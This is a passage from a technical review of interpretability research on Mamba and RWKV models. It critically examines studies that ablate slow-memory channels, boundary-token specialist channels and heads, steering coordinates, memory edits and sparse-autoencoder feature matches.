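Without rotation, quantization hurt the models with decays much less, and those with separate decays least. With all the rotations applied, the differences nearly vanished, so they came mainly from how the large values were spread over the axes. Models with higher kurtosis in the residual stream were also harder to quantize. Separate decays therefore went with weaker residual outliers, which counts against the idea that per-channel memory produces those outliers. But these decays belong to key channels, and the experiment included no Mamba-1 layer with a separate step size for each inner channel.

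The softmax models had one dominant residual channel with nearly the same large value at every token. Setting it to zero at the input to the queries, keys and values raised perplexity by 389 percent in the softmax model above, while replacing it with its average raised perplexity by only 2.7 percent. The model needed the channel as a constant offset, and its variation from token to token had little effect. In a recurrent model with separate decays, a write gate and the delta rule, zeroing the dominant channel raised perplexity by 9.9 percent, and replacing it with its average raised perplexity by 1.7 percent. Pierro and Abreu did not compare zeroing with averaging in their experiment on Mamba.

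## Removing or altering the channels that hold long memory

To find out what a model uses its slow channels for, a researcher has to erase or change the memory in those channels, rather than disturb every channel a little as rounding and rotation do, and then test something that depends on that memory. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* does this with a list-learning task from psychology, in which people tend to remember the first and last items better than those in the middle.

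### Recall of the first item in a list

Each prompt contains 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by a query that repeats the subject and relation of one statement and leaves the model to supply the object. Subjects, relations and objects are single tokens, and no name occurs in two statements. With 50 prompts for each list position, Falcon Mamba 7B recalled the first and last objects well and the middle ones poorly. The drop in the middle was larger when all the statements used the same relation.

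To find the channels behind the good recall of early items, the researchers computed a memory coefficient for every memory cell. Like Ye and colleagues' cumulative decay, the coefficient is a product of decays, but it runs from the second token to the last one before the query and is not averaged over a channel's cells. A channel counts as a long-term memory channel if more than 70 percent of its cells (at least 12 of 16) have a coefficient of at least 0.7.

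The longer the list, the slower a channel must be. A statement with its full stop takes four tokens, so eight statements fill 32 tokens. To keep 70 percent of its content over that distance, a cell needs a half-life of about 60 tokens. With 128 statements, it needs about 990. On short lists, the channels labeled slow therefore include some that Ye and colleagues' method would count as local in some models.

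These channels clustered in a few layers of Falcon Mamba, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most of them, the researchers set the selected channels' decays to zero at the first statement. Recall of the first object fell sharply, but it hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

The result held at several thresholds. Intervening in a single layer was enough to lower recall, even when 90 percent of a channel's cells had to pass, and adding layers increased the drop. Mamba-1.4B needed interventions in more layers, and its recall fell most with both thresholds at 0.5. The researchers chose those settings because they gave the largest drop, so the effect in that model is probably somewhat overstated. The drop was smaller at 32 statements, which they attribute to the model's poor recall of the first item even without intervention.

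### What zeroing the decay erases

A memory cell whose decay is zero at some token loses everything it held before, but it still stores that token itself. For the statement "Mike likes Sara", the effect depends on where the zero falls:

| Token with zero decay | What the channel loses | What it still stores from the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mike | Anything before the statement | Mike, likes, Sara |
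| likes | Mike | likes, Sara |
| Sara | Mike, likes | Sara |
| The full stop | Mike, likes, Sara | Nothing |

The researchers set the decays to zero at the "timestep of the first triplet", although a triplet has three tokens. If they zeroed the decays at all three, the selected channels lost the subject and the relation but kept what they wrote at "Sara", the answer. They describe this as blocking early information from entering the channels, but that would require zeroing the write term instead.

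The channels may keep more than the name. Layers before 17 could have added information about "Mike" to the residual vector at "Sara", so a channel could store the pairing of the two names at that token. Recall fell anyway, which suggests that it also depended on something the channels had stored earlier. That could be the subject or, if the prompt began with a beginning-of-sequence token, information from that token. Zeroing the decays only at "Mike" would test the effect of the beginning-of-sequence token, and zeroing them at the full stop would remove the entire statement.

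Wiping the memory of some channels has an advantage over setting their inputs to zero. It leaves the step sizes of the other channels in that layer unchanged, so the damage must start with the lost content.

The random control is weaker than it looks because most randomly chosen channels probably forget the first statement long before the query. Wiping them at that point removes content that would have disappeared anyway. Information about the first item has to be held in channels that retain it until the query, so any intervention that hits enough of them is likely to reduce recall. A stricter control would wipe a random half of the long-memory channels, or channels that narrowly miss the threshold. This could show whether the model depends on particular slow channels or only on having enough of them.

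The experiment supports the name "long-term memory channels" for the set as a whole, because these channels decay slowly and the model needs some of their content to recall early items. It doesn't show that one channel stores names and another stores relations, or that the channels hold only list items. It also doesn't rule out that a different set of channels would be just as necessary.

The set of channels may also change with the text, because the researchers selected it using the decays on one input. In another experiment, they repeated one token every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 positions in a 64-token sequence. The average Δ was lower when the token recurred more often, so a channel could pass the threshold on a repetitive text and fail it on a varied one. The researchers also attribute the deeper dip in lists that repeat a relation to faster forgetting, which fits badly with this result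 because a lower Δ means slower forgetting.

Starting the memory of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of zeros also improved recall of the middle items. The random numbers contained no information about the list, so a change in recall at one position isn't enough to show that the altered cells stored an item.

### Channels chosen by their effect on recall

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, selected channels by their estimated effect on recall rather than by their decays. Their prompts consist of random tokens in which one anchor token keeps returning, each time with a different successor. After the last anchor, a model that recalls the sequence gives extra probability to the earlier successors. They scored each channel c by the average of

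|u_c · ∂ log p / ∂u_c|,

where u_c is the number that a layer adds to residual channel c, and p is the probability of the correct token. They then set the contributions of the top 1, 5 or 10 percent of channels to zero in Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B, and compared this with zeroing equally many random channels. The chosen channels mattered clearly more than random ones only at 5 and 10 percent.

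The score approximates how much log p would change if u_c were zero, so we would expect zeroing the top channels to do more damage than zeroing random ones. These are residual channels, which have no decay of their own. A residual outlier could score highly because its u_c is large, whether or not it carries anything from earlier tokens. Pierro and Abreu had found that zeroing residual outliers ruins Mamba's predictions on LAMBADA. The experiment shows that recall depends more on some residual coordinates than on others, but it doesn't show where the model stores the sequence.

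### Changing every decay in RWKV-4

RWKV-4's decays are fixed parameters, so a researcher can change a memory length directly and rerun the model. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) does this with the 169-million-parameter model and measures how strongly the mixing weights concentrate on one token. The measure is the largest share of the total weight that any one token receives, summed over all positions in a 128-token sequence. Concentration begins at the first layer where this share averages more than 0.20, compared with about 0.008 (1/128) if the weight were spread evenly.

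| Decay in all channels | Highest share in any layer | Depth at which concentration begins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 17 percent |
| As learned | 0.28 | 42 or 50 percent |
| Heavy | 0.083 | Never |
| So steep that only the most recent token survives | 0.015 | Never |

Balasubramanian gives both 42 and 50 percent for the learned decays. In a 12-layer model, the two figures are one layer apart.

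He had expected a longer memory to spread the weight over more tokens and delay concentration, but it had the opposite effect. At the other extreme, the share of 0.015 follows almost entirely from arithmetic. With the steepest decay, an RWKV-4 channel averages only the current and previous tokens, so each token can receive weight from at most two of the 128 positions, and its share cannot exceed 2/128, or 0.016, whatever the model has learned.

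Without decay, the share of 0.288 must come mainly from differences between keys. If all keys were equal and the current token had no special weight, the first token would have the largest share, about 0.04. Balasubramanian's correlations are consistent with this. Without decay, the weight a token received from late positions correlated at +0.36 with the size of its key and at −0.09 with how recent it was. With the learned decays, the two correlations were +0.17 and +0.20, and with heavier decay the correlation with recency rose towards +0.43. The decays thus determine how much influence a token with a large key keeps as newer tokens arrive.

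The experiment changes all channels together, so we can't tell from it which ones are responsible. Doubling every decay rate halves every half-life and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Removing the decays makes all channels equally persistent, including those whose memory had lasted only a token or two. Concentration might start earlier because these fast channels have become slow, or because the slow ones no longer fade at all. The measured outcome is a statistic of the mixing weights, so it doesn't show how much the model's predictions suffer. Balasubramanian notes that the extreme settings take the model outside the conditions it was trained for.

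A more specific test would shuffle the learned decays among the channels of a layer, keeping the same set of half-lives. If predictions became much worse, that would suggest the model depends on which channel has which memory length. Researchers could also remove the decay from only the slowest-decaying tenth of channels and compare the result with doing the same to a random tenth.

Balasubramanian's test on Mamba has the same limitation because it froze the step sizes of all channels at once. Fixing them at their mean, so that they no longer responded to individual tokens, lowered peak concentration by 0.17 to 0.28 in models whose peaks were 0.23 to 0.31. This supports selection as a cause but doesn't identify any responsible channel.

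### Coordinates described as "delta-sensitive"

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) amplifies parts of a model instead of removing them. In Mamba-130M, the paper focuses on layer 20, where an entropy measure computed from the layer's parameters spikes. It calls the amplified units subspaces, a word that usually means sets of directions, but each unit has a single index from 0 to 767 and so is one coordinate of a 768-number vector. Mamba-130M has 768 residual channels and 1,536 inner channels, so the units are probably coordinates of the layer's output, after the output projection has mixed the inner channels.

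Mohan and colleagues select "delta-sensitive" coordinates by how much their activations vary across a large collection of text, which does not establish a connection with memory length, despite the name. They introduce Δ as Mamba's step size, but their list of metrics uses it for a perturbation of the input. Neither the variation in activations nor the perturbation measures a channel's step size, and they also apply the procedure to Hyena, which has no step sizes. In Mamba-130M it selects 668 of the 768 coordinates (87 percent), so the selected group is hardly a narrow bottleneck.

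They report a 394.1 percent rise in perplexity when they ablate units related to factual knowledge. This matches the result for one of the nine kinds of fact they tested, the original network of a television programme, where perplexity rose from 44.60 to 220.37. Across all nine, the rises range from 46 percent for continents to 475 percent for capitals, with a median of 128 percent.

For comparison, they ablated units in GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size, and perplexity fell for seven of the nine kinds of fact. They conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping units. But the ablation may have damaged Mamba more because it removed more units. In their measurements for facts about capitals, the sets of knowledge units for different prompts shared about 470 to 480 of the 768 coordinates in Mamba's last layer, but only 60 to 76 in GPT-2's. If the perplexity test used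 sets like these, it removed far more of Mamba's last layer than of GPT-2's.

Coordinates can also look necessary when removed one at a time but harmful when removed together. Mohan and colleagues set each of 668 selected coordinates to zero individually, and 435 of these removals lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2 percent. Removing all 668 together raised accuracy from 63.5 to 78.0 percent, while removing a random group lowered it to 50.0 percent.

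To steer the model, they multiply those 435 coordinates by five and another 155, whose removal made little difference, by two. On the text they used for tuning, a factor of five raised accuracy from 47.0 to 48.5 percent. Across seven models and six benchmarks, they report an average improvement of 8.27 percent. In the control experiment, on the instruction-following test IFEval, steering the selected coordinates left accuracy unchanged at 72.5 percent, while steering random ones lowered it to 67.0. This shows that the selected coordinates tolerate amplification better than random ones, but not that amplifying them helps. Elsewhere, however, the paper reports its largest gain on IFEval.

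One of their ablations, of the learned step-size offsets in layer 20, does affect memory lengths, and it changed 45 percent of the model's predictions. If the ablation set the offsets to zero, a typical Δ would rise to about 0.69, and a cell with A = −1 would have a half-life of one token. Nearly all the layer's slow channels would then become fast. Like the RWKV experiment, this ablation changes every channel at once, so it can't show which ones the model needed.

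Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It runs three scans side by side, with starting decays of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, or half-lives of about 2, 7 and 34 tokens. The 130-million-parameter version scored 82.0 percent on a long-text question-answering test, against 66.7 percent for the original Mamba. They justify the change by saying that all channels in Mamba share one step size, which is fixed after training, but neither claim is true of Mamba-1. Stable-Mamba also adds sparse attention, extra gates and other changes that they did not test separately, so the improvement can't be credited to the additional memory lengths.

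### Editing what the memory contains

Wiping or rescaling a channel changes everything it holds, but learning what kind of information the memory carries requires changing one item and leaving the rest in place. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, try to do this by treating all of a layer's memory cells as one long vector and looking for directions in it that correspond to words.

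Wang and Reid compute how a small change in each memory cell affects the model's final residual vector, then average this over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix converts a layer's memory into the coordinates of the final layer, where the model's output weights can turn it into scores for words. They tested whether the method finds concepts that a model needs but doesn't write down, such as "Seattle" when a question mentions only the Space Needle. In a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, reading the memory recovered such concepts better than reading the residual stream in all six families of tasks. On order-of-operations problems, the recovery score was 0.795 for the memory and 0.460 for the residual stream, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier words in a list also remained readable from the memory while their visibility in the residual stream changed.

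Wang and Reid then moved the memory away from one word's direction and towards another's, for example from "Canada" to "Brazil", in the middle half of the layers. Such edits could put the new word among the model's five most likely answers. They worked less well when the model had to reason from the edited concept. For example, when the model has to name a country's language, replacing Brazil with Mexico should change the answer to Spanish, but such edits often made the model output the new concept itself.

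Each of these directions can involve any number of channels, and each channel can contribute to many directions. Wiping the slow channels in layer 17 of Falcon Mamba could therefore remove parts of many stored words at once. The group would then be necessary for recall even if no single channel represented anything in particular. Applying Wang and Reid's method to the same model would show how much of each word's direction lies in the long-memory channels, and whether that part is concentrated in a few of them or spread across hundreds.

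## Boundary-token channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2

The wiping experiments on Falcon Mamba selected channels by how slowly they forget. Jiang and Zhang (2026) instead selected them by the tokens on which their step size Δ rises. They studied the state sink, an unusually high Δ activation on tokens that mark a boundary, such as newlines and the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). The name comes from the attention sink in transformers, where many heads give the first token a large weight whatever follows it. Jiang and Zhang asked whether the model depends at boundaries on the same units that stand out when Δ is measured. They compared Mamba-1, where every inner channel has its own Δ, with Mamba-2, where the channels of a head share one.

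*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes a high Δ as nearly resetting the memory, but this description fits a newline better than BOS. The memory is still empty when BOS arrives at the start of a text, so a high Δ can only make the channel write BOS more strongly. A unit can therefore have the same high Δ on both tokens with different effects.

### How the probe picks specialists

Jiang and Zhang sorted tokens into four classes, including BOS, newlines and punctuation. For each unit (a channel in Mamba-1, a head in Mamba-2), they averaged the softplus input over each class. A unit counted as active on a class if its score exceeded 0.5. They call these scores mean differentials in the appendix, which suggests that 0.5 is a rise above some baseline. When the step size Δ is small, such a rise multiplies it by about 1.6, so a unit can count as active without coming close to erasing its memory.

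A unit active only on BOS is a BOS specialist, one active on exactly two classes is a dual unit, and one active on three or more is a generalist. BOS specialists made up 19.4 to 29.4 percent of the channels in Mamba-1 models, but 4.9 to 8.2 percent of the heads in Mamba-2 models. Dual heads were much more common in the larger Mamba-2 models, making up 27 percent of heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 35 percent in the 2.7-billion-parameter one.

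Specialists are common in Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers of 5,120 inner channels, so 29.4 percent is about 96,000 channels. The number of specialists also depends on the threshold. In the smaller of these two Mamba-2 models, the number of BOS specialists rose from 142 at a threshold of 0.3 to 434 at 1.0. A higher threshold can create specialists because a head that met the lower threshold on both BOS and newlines may meet the higher one only on BOS.

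### The cost of silencing them

Jiang and Zhang measured the damage from an ablation as the increase in the model's loss, in nats. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so each additional nat divides p by e, or about 2.7. An increase of 0.16 nats lowers p by 15 percent, and an increase of 7.3 nats divides it by about 1,500.

They silenced all BOS specialists in every layer and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after BOS in 30 documents. They repeated this with 30 random sets of the same number of other units and subtracted the average loss across those sets. For comparison, they ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of transformers, silencing attention heads that, at boundary tokens, gave BOS more than 0.10 of their attention on average.

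| Model | Unit | Extra loss compared with random sets (nats) | Probability of the correct token divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | Channel | +3.76 | 43 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | Channel | +2.13 | 8.4 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | Head | +1.12 | 3.1 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | Head | +1.84 | 6.3 |
| Pythia, 160M | Attention head | +0.59 | 1.8 |
| Pythia, 410M | Attention head | +1.25 | 3.5 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | Attention head | +2.22 | 9.2 |
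| Pythia, 2.8B | Attention head | +1.58 | 4.9 |

In all three designs, the units chosen for their response to BOS matter more than random ones just after BOS. The Mamba-2 and Pythia results also held on a second set of texts sampled from the Pile. Effect sizes are harder to compare across designs because the ablations removed different shares of the channels. In the largest Mamba-1 model the ablation removed 29 percent of the inner channels, and in the largest Mamba-2 model only 5 percent, with nearly the same effect on loss. The Mamba-2 ablation was therefore about five times as damaging per channel removed.

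The scores also cover only about 240 tokens per test, all close to a boundary, so they don't show how much the rest of the text depends on these units.

A harsher intervention on Mamba-1 raised the loss about ten times as much, by 20 to 32 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase of 20 means the intervention made the model confidently wrong. We can learn little from this about what the channels normally do.

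### A second set of heads that shares almost none of the first

Jiang and Zhang then checked whether the Mamba-2 specialists are the only heads with this effect. They selected an equal number of heads by highest activation instead and ablated both sets. Each set had 251 heads in the smaller model and 254 in the larger, and the two sets shared only 11 and 13 heads, respectively.

The table gives the extra loss on WikiText-2, in nats, compared with random sets of the same size. "After BOS" covers the first eight tokens of a text, and "newline" covers positions where the next token is a newline.

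| Heads silenced | After BOS, 1.3B | After BOS, 2.7B | Newline, 1.3B | Newline, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All BOS specialists | +0.81 | +1.70 | +1.76 | +6.79 |
| All top-activation heads | +3.22 | +2.40 | +8.24 | +7.34 |
| The 11 or 13 heads in both sets | +1.02 | +1.26 | +1.21 | +3.40 |
| Specialists outside the shared group | −1.11 | +0.82 | −1.29 | +6.58 |
| Top-activation heads outside the shared group | +2.01 | −0.16 | +3.53 | +1.68 |

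The top-activation set did more damage than the specialists in every column. A researcher who used only the specialist probe could have concluded that the specialists were the mechanism for handling BOS and would have missed heads that matter at least as much. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single probe finds one set of causally important heads, but not necessarily the only one.

The shared heads complicate this conclusion. In the larger model, the 13 shared heads account for 1.26 nats after BOS, and the other 241 top-activation heads do no more damage than random ones. In the smaller model, the 240 specialists outside the shared group do less damage than random heads. For BOS, the two probes agree on a few heads with a large effect per head, and most of the remaining labels are uninformative in one model or the other. Newline prediction in the larger model is a clearer case of non-uniqueness,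 because the heads outside the shared group still have large effects for both probes.

Small differences in these tables should be given little weight. The same 251 specialists scored +1.12 in the main comparison and +0.81 here, so a score can change by a few tenths of a nat depending on how the random sets and documents are used in the calculation.

### Heads that respond alike without mattering alike

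The dual heads respond to both BOS and newlines, so they might handle boundaries in general. For each group of heads, Jiang and Zhang collected the average Δ activations into one vector for BOS and another for newlines. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.89 to 0.90 for the dual heads and 0.53 to 0.54 for the BOS specialists.

That resemblance was weak evidence, because random heads from the same depths reached 0.82 to 0.86 and generalists reached 0.90 to 0.91. Ablation did not support it either. On WikiText-2, silencing the larger model's dual heads raised the loss on newlines by 5.79 nats less than silencing random heads did, whereas silencing the BOS specialists raised it by 7.42 nats more. On the Pile sample, silencing the dual heads raised it by only 0.53 nats more than silencing random heads did.

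The name "BOS specialist" doesn't describe these heads' function well either. In the larger Mamba-2 model, silencing them on WikiText-2 raised the loss by 7.32 nats on newlines but only 1.73 after BOS. On the Pile sample, the loss rose more after BOS (2.39 nats) than on newlines (1.64). Jiang and Zhang suggest that BOS and newlines go together in WikiText-2, where newlines structure each article, whereas the Pile also contains code and other text in which newlines have many uses. A label based on one corpus may therefore not fit another.

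### Changing Δ or silencing the output

Since the probe reads Δ, we would expect interventions on Δ to reproduce the damage. Jiang and Zhang tested this on the BOS specialists by replacing Δ with its median, setting it to zero, and silencing the unit's output. Each cell below gives the change in loss in nats, first after BOS and then on newlines, with no random baseline subtracted.

| Model | Δ set to zero | Δ set to its median | Output silenced |
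|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | +3.02 / +0.93 | +0.30 / +0.65 | +3.97 / +1.15 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | +1.71 / +0.03 | +0.39 / +3.03 | +1.87 / +0.62 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | +0.10 / −0.08 | +0.09 / −0.03 | +1.49 / +3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | +0.03 / +0.16 | +0.03 / +0.16 | +1.73 / +7.32 |

In Mamba-2, no change to Δ moved the loss by more than 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The Δ signal therefore helps find important heads, but the way Δ responds to individual tokens accounts for little of what those heads do.

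The Mamba-1 results look different mainly because "setting Δ to zero" is a different operation there, as Jiang and Zhang point out. In Mamba-1 they zeroed the final step size, which makes the decay 1 and the write strength 0. A channel with Δ = 0 from the first token never stores anything, so this is almost the same as silencing its scan. In Mamba-2 they zeroed only the token-dependent part of Δ, and the learned offset kept the memory updating at a constant rate.

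Replacing Δ with its median allows a fairer comparison. After BOS, this raised the loss by 0.30 and 0.39 nats in the two Mamba-1 models and by 0.09 and 0.03 nats in the two Mamba-2 models. Silencing the output raised it much more in every model. So the Mamba-1 channels also seem to matter mostly through something other than a token-by-token change in Δ. The exception is Mamba-2.8B after newlines, where the loss rose by 3.03 nats, but in three of the newline tests on Mamba-1, intervening on random channels raised the loss more than intervening on the specialists.

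Bhattacharya found a similar pattern when he repeated his memory-cell test on two Mamba-2 models. Choosing the cells separately for each text gave about 0.77 times the error of a fixed choice. This ratio barely changed (0.74 and 0.77) when he held Δ at its average, but rose to 0.96 and 0.97 when he held B at its average.

Δ also worked poorly when he used it to choose half the cells in Mamba-130M. Perplexity rose to 52.5, compared with 14.2 when he made a fixed choice by average contribution and 127 when he chose at random.

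Silencing a Mamba-2 head with large outputs also scales up the remaining heads, because the normalization comes after the gate, as *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* describes. Changing Δ mostly avoids this side effect, so rescaling could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of intervention.

### Retrieval from a longer text

The loss after BOS is a narrow measure, so Jiang and Zhang also tested retrieval. They hid a piece of information at one of three depths in a 1,024-token text and asked for it at the end, with ten trials at each depth. A trial succeeded if the average loss on the answer was below 3 nats, equivalent to a geometric mean probability above about 5 percent per token.

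| Units silenced | Mamba-1, 2.8B | Mamba-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| BOS specialists | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| One random set of the same size | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Non-specialists with the highest Δ activation, same number in each layer | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Without the specialists, the average loss on the answer was 8.7 nats in Mamba-1 and 9.7 in Mamba-2, close to the 10.8 of a random guess. The specialists therefore also matter beyond the first eight tokens after BOS.

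The last row reverses the contrast between the two designs, since only the specialists were necessary in Mamba-2, while other channels with a high Δ activation were also necessary in Mamba-1. Jiang and Zhang take this as a sign that several different sets of channels matter in Mamba-1. But they also say that uniqueness does not fail at the level of Mamba-1 channels. That is hard to reconcile with this result, because the high-activation control shares no channels with the specialists, and removing it destroyed retrieval just as completely.

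Silencing all 1,810 of Mamba-2's dual heads left 40 percent of the retrievals intact, although they outnumber the 254 specialists by seven to one. This gives some support to the specialist label, which does capture something about retrieval in this model even though it doesn't identify a unique set of heads after BOS.

### Does a separate Δ explain the difference?

Jiang and Zhang propose that specialists are common in Mamba-1 and rare in Mamba-2 because Mamba-2's gate is coarser. Each Mamba-1 channel has its own Δ, so a channel can respond to BOS alone. A Mamba-2 head applies one Δ to all its channels, so overlapping groups of heads handle each class of boundary token, rather than a single dedicated unit. They predict the same pattern in any design where several channels share one gate.

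Having fewer units alone is not enough to produce the Mamba-2 pattern. The larger Mamba-2 has 80 heads per layer, or 20 for each of the four token classes, so some heads may have to serve more than one class. To test whether this explains the pattern, Jiang and Zhang divided the 5,120 channels in each layer of Mamba-2.8B, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, into random groups of up to 64 and classified each group by its average activation. BOS specialists made up 29 to 30 percent of the groups at every group size, compared with 5 percent of Mamba-2 heads.

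The control can't show that sharing Δ produces it. A Mamba-2 head has one Δ throughout training, so the model can learn to put content that needs the same memory length into the same head. Jiang and Zhang grouped the Mamba-1 channels at random, and only after training. They also note that random groups of 64 channels have nearly the same average profile within a layer, so the probe labels either all the groups in a layer or none of them.

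If 29 percent of both single channels and these large groups are specialists, the response to BOS may belong to whole layers. About 19 of the 64 layers would then consist almost entirely of specialists, and the others would have few. Mamba-1 could produce this because all the step sizes in a layer come from the same small set of numbers. The two shares could also match by coincidence. Counting the specialists in each layer would settle the question.

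The causal effect is uneven across layers. In Mamba-130M, silencing the specialists in the first layer alone raised the loss by 1.81 nats, 46 percent of the effect of silencing them in all layers. In Mamba-2.8B, the first layer accounted for 13 percent. In both models, silencing the specialists in the middle third of the layers raised the loss by only about 0.05 nats more than silencing random channels. The channels in those layers also have separate step sizes (Δ), and the probe labeled some of them specialists, so a separate Δ is not enough to make a specialist important.

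Other ways of choosing sink units also agree poorly with the probe. Jiang and Zhang compared its specialists with the top units on four measures:

- Ye and colleagues' measure of memory length;
- Chiang and colleagues' measure of activation outliers;
- how often the number entering the softplus exceeds 0.7;
- how slowly the learned values of A make the memory fade.

They had predicted that at least three of the four would overlap with the specialists by more than 0.4, measured as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlaps were only 0.07 to 0.15, and about 0.05 would occur by chance. The target may have been too strict for Mamba-1. If they compared the top 10 percent of channels with a specialist set of 29 percent, the overlap could not have exceeded 0.34 even if every one of those channels was a specialist.

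Memory length and the tendency to reset were almost unrelated in Mamba-1. A channel whose Δ often rises should forget sooner, so Jiang and Zhang expected a rank correlation below −0.3. The correlation was between −0.02 and +0.20 in the four Mamba-1 models, and −0.28, −0.44 and −0.44 in the three Mamba-2 models. The two versions probably differ because a Mamba-1 channel's memory length also depends on its row of A, while a Mamba-2 head's single decay follows directly from its Δ.

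Δ is therefore more closely linked to memory length in Mamba-2, where all channels in a head share one Δ, than in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own, so inferring a channel's role from its Δ is less reliable in Mamba-1.

The Pythia results also fit poorly with the proposed explanation. An attention head applies one weight to all the coordinates of its value vector, so it also gates more coarsely than it computes. Taken literally, the explanation predicts many dual heads in Pythia, but only 2 to 12 percent of its heads were dual, and ablating them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats compared with ablating random sets. The explanation could be defended on the grounds that an attention head computes a separate weight for every pair of tokens, while a Mamba-2 head has only one Δ per token, and that the thresholds for attention and Δ are not comparable. But that defence implies that coarse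 gating alone is not enough to predict dual heads.

Besides sharing Δ, Mamba-2 differs from Mamba-1 in having 128 state indices instead of 16, computing Δ from the residual vector, and adding a normalization. State size matters in particular because *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) links oversized states to an inability to forget. If a larger state makes a model less likely to reset at boundaries, Mamba-2 could have fewer BOS specialists even with a separate Δ for every channel. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that they did not isolate the effects of head size, state size or training data.

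One could distinguish these explanations by training two small models with the same data and memory size, one with a separate step size Δ for each channel and the other with a Δ shared by each group of channels.

### Sinks in the weights between tokens

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of channels and heads. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, where they measured a sink by a different method. They computed Ali and colleagues' hidden attention weights for 200 random channels in each layer of Falcon-Mamba-7B and counted the channels in which the first token's weight exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels grew with depth, and in the last layers the first token outweighed nearly all the others. The first token's score, averaged over layers, was also the highest of any position.

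They present this as the first observation of an attention sink in state-space models. It is consistent with Jiang and Zhang's finding that the first token has a special role, but it doesn't confirm their causal results, because a large weight on a token doesn't show that later layers use the information in that token. The weights in Falcon-Mamba also concentrate on the first token mainly in late layers, while the causal effect in Mamba-130M is strongest in the first layer. The models differ greatly in size, so these results could both be right.

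Nguyen and colleagues also analysed a simplified Mamba mathematically, treating its layers as one continuous process in which each token's vector always has length 1. Their main theorem is that, for almost any starting vectors, all later tokens converge to the direction of the first token or its opposite. They assumed that every channel has the same step size Δ and decay, so a sink of this kind doesn't need a separate Δ for each channel.

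Separate step sizes also matter in another of their theorems, about the first token alone. If each channel's Δ depends only on that channel's own value, and some further conditions hold, the first token's vector moves towards the coordinate axis on which it was largest at the start. The channel with the largest value has the largest Δ and grows fastest, and rescaling the vector to length 1 then shrinks the others. In simulations with random parameters, 94 of 100 first-token vectors ended on an axis.

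In this way, separate step sizes could make one channel stand out at the start of a text. But the simplified model leaves out the input and output projections, so the scan acts on the same coordinates in every layer. In a real Mamba model, these projections mix the channels between scans, so a channel that stands out in one layer may not stand out in the next.

One could compute both the Δ score and the hidden attention weight on BOS for the same channels in Falcon-Mamba. A high Δ on BOS strengthens the write, but a channel carries that content to distant tokens only if its later step sizes stay small. The probe would label a channel a BOS specialist whether it forgot BOS within ten tokens or kept it for a thousand, but only the second kind would appear as a sink in the hidden attention weights.

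## Single channels compared with learned dictionary features

Researchers used some measurement to choose which channels to ablate in the studies of slow channels and BOS specialists. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions, each of which can involve any number of channels. If single channels are good units of explanation, they should do about as well as these learned directions on the same test.

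### Matching Mamba's features with a transformer's

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, and of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Both models have 768 residual channels, and each autoencoder has 24,576 features.

Features in different dictionaries have no common numbering, so the study matched them by behaviour. It ran Pythia and Mamba on one million tokens of web text and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature, it then searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most closely correlated activations. A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall together on the same tokens.

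| What they compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders for two Pythia models with different random starts | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders for Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia's feedforward neurons and Mamba's inner channels | Close to 0 |

Replacing the transformer with Mamba lowered the average feature match by only 0.02 more than retraining the same transformer did. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95, and matched features usually sat at about the same relative depth.

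Many of the best matches are between simple features. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate features for complexity and found that pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single kind of token, such as a punctuation mark. Pairs between about 0.3 and 0.8 tended to be more complex, and features whose best match was below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Any two models that read the same text can have matching features for commas, so the average of 0.74 is weaker evidence about complex features than it seems.

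They repeated the study with the 169-million-parameter RWKV-4 and found slightly lower correlations. They suggest the autoencoders' training or some unknown factor could explain the difference, and don't claim that RWKV resembles a transformer less than Mamba does.

All these dictionaries describe residual activations. A Mamba layer's output projection combines all the layer's inner channels before writing to the residual stream, so a residual feature could come from one inner channel or from hundreds. Even a perfect match between Mamba's and Pythia's features would not show how Mamba's inner channels produce them.

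### The baseline with single inner channels

Only the last row of the table involves inner channels. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's feedforward neurons with Mamba's activations after the SiLU and found almost no similarity. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which 1 to 5 percent of neurons matched between transformers that differed only in their random initialization.

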